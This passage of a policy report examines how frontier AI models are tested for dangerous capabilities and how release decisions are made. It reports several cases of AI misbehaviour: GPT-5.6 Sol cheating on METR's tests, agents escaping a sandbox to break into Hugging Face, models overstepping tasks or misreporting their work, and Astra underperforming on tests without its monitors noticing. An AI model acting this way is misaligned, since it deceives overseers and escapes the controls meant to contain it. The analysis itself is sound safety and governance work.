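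Neither number is a reliable guide for a model in 2026, because both come from one old model, on tasks that mostly had little to do with danger. A fixed allowance also doesn't work near the top of the scale, since a model that scores 97 per cent can't gain another 8 points. METR's scores for these agents had a margin of error of about 6 points either way. With the same error here, the true score could be 36 per cent, and adding the smaller allowance would bring it to 44, just below the threshold.

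For an open-weight model, the allowance for future techniques has to cover any that people may invent while copies exist. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a developer probably cannot build a test that replicates the efforts of the entire research community. It recommends either forecasting improvements or testing under current conditions and retesting as methods advance. But the developer can respond to later results only if it still controls the weights.

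### Forecasting rare outputs

A developer may also need to know whether an output that never appeared in testing will turn up among billions of requests. To forecast this, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output in response to each test query, even if that probability was far too low for the output to appear in an ordinary test. They then looked at how the highest probabilities rose as they tried more queries.

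Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* reaches. The forecast assumes that for large *n*,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *B*/*n*^*k*

The researchers estimate the constants *B* and *k* from the ten queries with the highest probabilities.

Suppose the top query in 100 works once in a million attempts, and the top query in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The left side of the equation, calculated with natural logarithms, has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The formula predicts that it will fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the top query in 10,000 should work about once in 460 attempts, and the top query in 100,000 about once in 60. A tester who ran the first 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen none of them work.

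Jones and colleagues tested this with requests about 19 dangerous substances, using two Claude models and their base models. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. The average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. But the forecasts were too low, which is the worse error in a safety test, only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical model.

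Later work supports the general approach. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. Estimates from 30 per cent of this collection reliably predicted the chance that the rest contained a query above various risk levels. That is a modest extrapolation, from about 2,300 queries to 5,400.

Both methods rely on the test queries being a fair sample of later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. Researchers must also specify an output before they can measure its probability. A developer could therefore estimate how often a known but rare skill will appear, but could not find an unknown skill this way.

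### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tests a new model on real conversations instead of invented queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counted instances of known kinds. After release, the researchers made the same measurements on real traffic to check their predictions.

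The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. For disallowed content alone, it was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that previously caused misbehaviour. The standard test doesn't measure the other kinds of misbehaviour.

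The assumption that the rate would not change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the rate better than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but was no better on average. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate for GPT-5.4 was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

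The main evidence that the audit can find something new comes from the same misbehaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later audit of simulated conversations showed that OpenAI could have found it before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour is fairly common. A behaviour that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

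All of these results concern misbehaviour in familiar use, not unknown capabilities. The conversations come from people who were using an older model. If the new model can identify anonymous authors, the simulation can reveal this only if somebody had asked the old one to try. Even then, the graders were looking for bad behaviour, so they could miss a surprisingly good answer. A developer could also grade the replies for quality and notice where the new model succeeds at something the old one could not do. This would catch progress on tasks that people already attempt, but not a use that nobody has thought of.

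The method also covers only part of how people use models. The ChatGPT data left out business accounts, the API and conversations with attached files. In long tasks, a model may call tools hundreds of times, and running an unreleased model on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with Codex. When the imitating model had the original code and records of earlier tool calls, among other things, a model trying to pick out the real record was right only about half the time. Williams and colleagues still warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

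Outsiders can make rougher forecasts without a company's private data. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations.

### When the test cannot measure the model

A test does little to rule out a dangerous capability if the model gets nearly everything right, because the result shows that the tasks were too easy but not how much harder a task the model could do. Having too few hard tasks causes a similar problem. METR (2026) expanded its collection of software tasks to 228, of which 31 take a skilled person at least 8 hours. If a model tried each of those 31 tasks once and failed them all, its true success rate on tasks like these could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

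METR encountered these limits when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the instructions ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of scaffold. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon at 50 per cent reliability depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts.

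| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may give too low a figure, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Seven months earlier, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

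METR did not consider any of the three readings a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach even the lower threshold, High. METR based its view on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR may well be right, but it was judging how unusual Sol was likely to be, and a trend would not reveal an unexpected leap in ability.

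### Models that recognise tests or hold back

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The tests covered mathematics, programming and undesirable behaviour. The format often revealed that a record came from a test, for example when a question looked like part of an exam.

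This shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, not that it was thinking about whether it was being tested while it worked. Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about oversight. They found them in 62 to 76 per cent of runs in tests for undesirable behaviour, but in 0.12 per cent of real conversations. In the replayed conversations, every measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use.

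A model's recognition that it is being tested matters less for a capability test than for a test of behaviour. A model that recognises a mathematics competition may still do its best. The score becomes misleading if the model performs below its ability, which is called sandbagging. The model could do this as its own strategy, or because its developer designed it to. METR's guidelines mention the worry that a developer could adjust a model to fail particular tests while keeping most of the underlying ability. This is harder to do when outsiders actively try to elicit that ability.

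Redwood Research sets out what testers would have to show before treating a low score as an upper limit on a model's ability. Testers who only prompt the model need to list the plausible reasons it might underperform, and argue that each is unlikely or has been removed by training. Fine-tuning the model on the task can help if the model also underperforms during fine-tuning and is penalised for it. If the training covers only a few tasks, it may not include the kind on which the model holds back. People may also fail to recognise underperformance in work they could not do or judge themselves.

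When Redwood Research wrote this, it thought models were barely capable of the strategic reasoning that targeted sandbagging requires. That judgement now looks out of date, because METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment. METR did not report that Sol had sandbagged. The main problem with its measurement was cheating, which tends to raise scores.

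One way to check whether a model is strategically underperforming is to read its reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be doing this. METR also used OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. But a review like this works only if the written reasoning shows what the model is trying to do. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to obscure their intentions.

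### What a negative finding should state

A bare statement that testers found nothing dangerous is almost impossible to assess, because readers cannot tell how hard the testers looked. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* criticises Meta for saying only that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" when it tested Llama 3.1 405B for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper also calls for results from before and after the developer adds safeguards, since a refusal reveals little about what the model could do without them.

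A defensible negative finding should cover at least five things:

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | The number and expertise of the testers, how long they worked, and which methods they tried | A failure after three days is weaker evidence than one after a month |
| Tools | The scaffold and tools, and any fine-tuning | A poor scaffold can hide an ability |
| Budget | Tokens per attempt, the number of attempts, and how testers chose among answers | Long tasks may need millions of tokens |
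| Checkpoint | The exact version, its safeguards, and how it differs from the released one | Further training can change the result |
| Expiry date | When the finding lapses, and which changes would end it sooner | Better methods may appear after the test |

Suppose four specialists spend 20 working days testing the release checkpoint with its refusals removed. They fine-tune it, give it a browser, a command line and the developer's own harness, and have it attempt each of 60 dangerous tasks ten times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's hacking tests averaged $10 an attempt. At that rate, the 600 attempts would cost about $6,000, probably much less than the specialists' time. The model completes 9 of the 60 tasks (15 per cent) at least once.

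The model stays below the 45 per cent threshold from the earlier example with either allowance, at 23 or 41 per cent. But with only 60 tasks, its true score under the same method could be as high as about 26 per cent. It would then still be below the threshold with the 8-point allowance, at 34 per cent, but exceed it with the 26-point allowance, at 52 per cent. The testers could fairly report that the model was below the threshold for the methods they tried and for modest improvements on them. They should not extend that finding to a version with much more training, and they might have it expire after six months even if the weights stay the same.

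## Release decisions when capabilities are only partly known

If a negative finding no longer holds six months after release, the developer needs to be able to act on the model then. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard or switch the model off, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. The amount of testing a release needs therefore depends partly on how much of the release the developer could undo.

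### Four kinds of access

| Access | Who can explore the model | What the developer can observe | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees and invited testers | Nearly everything, if it monitors the work | All access, at once |
| Limited access | Approved people and organisations | Most requests and answers | One user's access, or everyone's |
| Public service | Anyone who signs up or pays | Requests and answers, but too many for people to read | One feature, one account or the whole service |
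| Open weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Only what people choose to publish | Nothing |

The last column covers only access. A developer can't undo an attack its model helped with or take back an answer somebody saved. Users can also train another model on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation, so some abilities can spread even if the weights don't. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it strengthened its protections against distillation for its November 2026 models.

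Wider access speeds up discovery, but it also lets more people come across a capability before the developer knows about it. In the earlier example of an ability that appears in one prompt in a million, the first public report took 100 days on average, by which time the ability would have appeared about 1,000 times. Suppose the developer instead admits only selected testers, who send a hundredth as many prompts but report one occurrence in ten rather than one in a thousand. The first report still takes 100 days on average, but the ability has appeared only about ten times by then.

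Careful testers can find a rare ability with much less exposure than a public release would involve, as long as they ask the right kind of question. Security engineers, for example, might never ask a model to name the author of an anonymous text. Limited access therefore works best for dangers that the developer can already identify. The public tries a wider range of tasks, but it includes people who would exploit a dangerous ability and tell nobody.

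### Internal use

A developer can stop internal use of a model faster than any other use, but by then the model may already have harmed somebody outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards removed, and of a more capable unreleased model. The agents escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that the public had access to neither version.

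Transformer also describes an unreleased model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on the internet. OpenAI stopped its staff from using the model, improved the safeguards and then returned it to internal use. It could do this quickly because the model had no outside customers. But OpenAI apparently did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the incident, so outsiders had no chance to look for similar behaviour in the meantime.

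After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring it then introduced. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computation as the work it covers. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it reached outside users, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

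The law requires much less. When Transformer's article appeared, California's SB 53 was the only one of three state laws on frontier AI in force. It requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They also file regular reports with the state, but the public can't read these, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices developers describe.

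Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI would now prefer to keep the most capable models inside the companies. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debate. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how large the difference is. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of the model.

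Keeping models internal would also mean that only a few thousand people with similar jobs could explore them. Those people can still find a great deal. OpenAI, for example, has used an unreleased model to help solve hundreds of mathematical problems. But the public would know even less about the best models than it does now, and independent researchers could rarely check the companies' claims.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

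On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond the task it was permitted to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

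OpenAI pulled the launch because of how the model tended to behave, not because of a newly discovered capability. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less likely to stop before a task was complete, but could carry on without asking and use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Jain said the balance between staying within limits and pushing through obstacles was hard to find. A better scaffold would not solve this, since a more persistent agent could also go further beyond what it was permitted to do.

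OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.2 Astra similar to GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Because OpenAI compared the new model with the last released one, the results don't show how much it improved on the shelved GPT-6.1.

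### Releasing a model without all of its abilities

A developer can also release a model while restricting its most dangerous uses. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public, because the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access to selected companies and software maintainers through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became common.

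Access limited to selected organisations can end abruptly. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 releases by four companies, lists Mythos among several models restricted in this way in early 2026. It also reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, which it had released widely, and the restricted version of Mythos. A defender in the middle of repairing its software could therefore lose a tool it relied on for reasons unrelated to its conduct.

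OpenAI followed a similar plan with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can develop attacks on many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work on the model except where the work met stricter security requirements.

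By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model had scored 100 per cent on an existing test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During this second test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Testing o3 on known flaws had similarly led to the discovery of new ones in the Linux kernel.

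OpenAI released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. Selected organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got the most advanced cyber capabilities at first, and wider access for defenders was to come later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate work to protect agencies and businesses.

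The public version of Astra still has these abilities. OpenAI restricts them by training the model to refuse certain requests, checking conversations automatically and watching for suspicious accounts. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. The other safeguards might still stop the attacker, and repeated attempts might reveal him. But restricting a public model depends on these safeguards working, whereas an attacker would have to break into OpenAI's computers to use a model kept internal.

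A developer can also become less able to see what its models are doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra revealed less incriminating information in its written reasoning than Sol did. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This was an adversarial experiment, and OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at respecting restrictions overall, but the result still weakens the argument that a developer can safely release a model because it will notice problems later.

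GPT-6.2 Astra shows how far a model's public behaviour can differ from its capabilities. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 53.5 per cent of attempts on an internal test of recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In response, OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help, and admitted that this made the newer model less useful for permitted security work. A customer comparing the two public versions could easily conclude that the newer model was worse at cybersecurity.

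OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all reserve their most capable cyber configurations for approved users, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The model a business can buy is therefore deliberately weaker than the one its developer has tested.

### Open weights

A developer can release a family of open-weight models in stages, but it cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. On 14 February it announced the model and published only a small version, with 124 million parameters. It held back the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full version on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

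The nine months gave people time to study the smaller versions and prepare for the larger one. Studying the smaller versions could not reveal an ability that only the full model had, and a lack of visible misuse was weak evidence about what people might find later. OpenAI also did not fully control the release timetable. In August 2019, the computer scientists Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own model of the same size, built by following OpenAI's description.

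In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. OpenAI tested the model it planned to publish and also tried to build the dangerous versions that other people might make from it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with a large computing budget and strong technical skills. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles in an environment where it could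 write and run code.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. It might have let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models did, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025, partly because of these results.

This is much better evidence than a test of the ordinary model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. The comparison with o3 was also useful because the public had already been using o3 for nearly four months. A developer that keeps its best model closed can learn from it before publishing the weights of a weaker one. But the result covers one skilled team using 2025 methods, and later methods may get more out of the same weights. People also did not fully know what o3 could do, as the Linux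 flaw had shown.

Open models also limit how long restrictions on closed ones can work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 16 October 2026 that the best open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed model had that many months earlier. If the lag stays the same, an open model will match GPT-6 Astra's cyber score in about March or April 2027.

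Two models with the same overall score can have different skills, so that date is only a rough guide. People can also keep improving an open model after Epoch has tested it. Later in October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. An open model well behind the frontier can therefore be dangerous if software companies are slow to distribute fixes.

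### When developers have to test again

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing and frequency of tests as an element that these policies share. The policies differ in what triggers a new test. The clearest example of a fixed interval between tests was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to its models' abilities.

The 2023 version of that policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months of accumulated improvements, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. A new technique might now wait up to six months for the next test instead of three, but testers could still find more if they used the extra time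 to try harder.

Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this system with reports on the risks from Anthropic's models, published every three to six months. The reports cover both the models' capabilities and the company's safeguards. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause for this reason only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version gives the public more regular information, but a bad result commits Anthropic less firmly to a particular action.

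OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires tests for new frontier models, for updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, and for major changes in how people can use a model, such as letting them fine-tune it or download its weights. It sets no fixed interval between tests. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, its testers should also try fine-tuning the model. The company treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to follow new techniques and "reassess our evaluations as needed".

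Under that wording, OpenAI has to decide whether an outsider's discovery is important enough to justify another test. Suppose a hobbyist invents a better scaffold four months after release, and the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's 2023 rule would have required a test within the next two months. OpenAI's framework would require one only if the company thought the scaffold mattered.

The European Union's code of practice calls for regular reviews and for new assessments when certain events occur. Companies that sign it agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and to match the efforts of likely misusers. They also agree to give evaluators enough time (at least 20 business days in most cases) and to keep collecting evidence after release, such as from users, incident reports and outside researchers.

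OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company meets these commitments. It repeats the statement about a lower bound and adds two useful rules. First, OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it cannot rule this out, as it did with Astra in August. Second, when OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions are close to the expiry date that a negative finding needs, but outsiders can use them only if they can read the record.

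Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. The company must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. These rules come closer to covering the hobbyist's scaffold, but OpenAI could consider an update without repeating the tests.

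| Policy | When the company tests or reviews a model again |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months |
| Anthropic, 2024 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
| Anthropic, 2026 | In a risk report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, 2025 | For new frontier models and major changes, and otherwise "as needed" |
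| OpenAI under the EU code | Considers updating its reports at least every six months, and sooner after certain changes |

Astra also shows how much these rules depend on the company's own judgement. For a model at the Critical level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. When it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached it, OpenAI paused only the work that lacked stricter controls. Eleven days later, it was still planning to update the framework. OpenAI could argue that its August announcements supplied the missing safeguards, but OpenAI itself wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided whether it had complied.

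### Whether to wait longer

The main argument for delaying release longer is that testers usually get days or weeks, while people can take months to discover a capability. More time would let testers try unfamiliar methods, repeat rare successes and run longer tasks. It would also let defenders prepare for what the testers find. OpenAI's view of the risks supports some caution. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, the company doubted that the industry could "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

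Delaying a release reveals more capabilities only if people use the time to search for them. In the imaginary model from the first section, people found four of ten capabilities within six months and seven within eighteen. A six-month delay would reveal those four only if a small group of testers searched as effectively as the wider public would have. The last three took at least two years to find, and no company is likely to wait that long. The best answer is to delay public access but give more outsiders controlled access in the meantime, so that they can explore the model.

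Delaying a model's release also withholds its benefits. If the model can find flaws in software, a delay leaves those flaws open to anyone who discovers them another way. Programmes like Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak reduce this harm by giving some defenders early access. They work less well for small hospitals or volunteers who maintain important software, because they may lack the contacts or staff to apply. Such programmes also don't help people who want the model for unrelated work, so a developer should restrict only the dangerous ability, rather than the whole model, if its safeguards are good enough to do so.

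Another argument against waiting is that developers learn things from public use that they cannot learn in a laboratory. This is true of surprising abilities, which may go unnoticed until an unusual user finds them. The argument is weaker for releasing a model with a known danger, since the developer already knows what to test and specialists may report far more of what they see than the public would. It hardly applies to open weights, because the developer sees only what users publish and can't use what it learns to protect the copies they already have.

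Competitors make any delay less effective, because a company that waits a year may see a rival release a similar model after six months. Others published a replica of GPT-2 before OpenAI finished its staged release, and Epoch's estimate suggests that restrictions on the best cyber models now give defenders roughly half a year. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

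Half a year is long enough to repair many flaws, and a rival's future release does not justify creating the same danger today. The argument also becomes self-fulfilling if every company uses it, because each one releases early expecting the others to. Companies could avoid this by agreeing to wait, but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement. According to Engadget, Altman has asked Congress to clarify whether an industry-wide slowdown would break that law.
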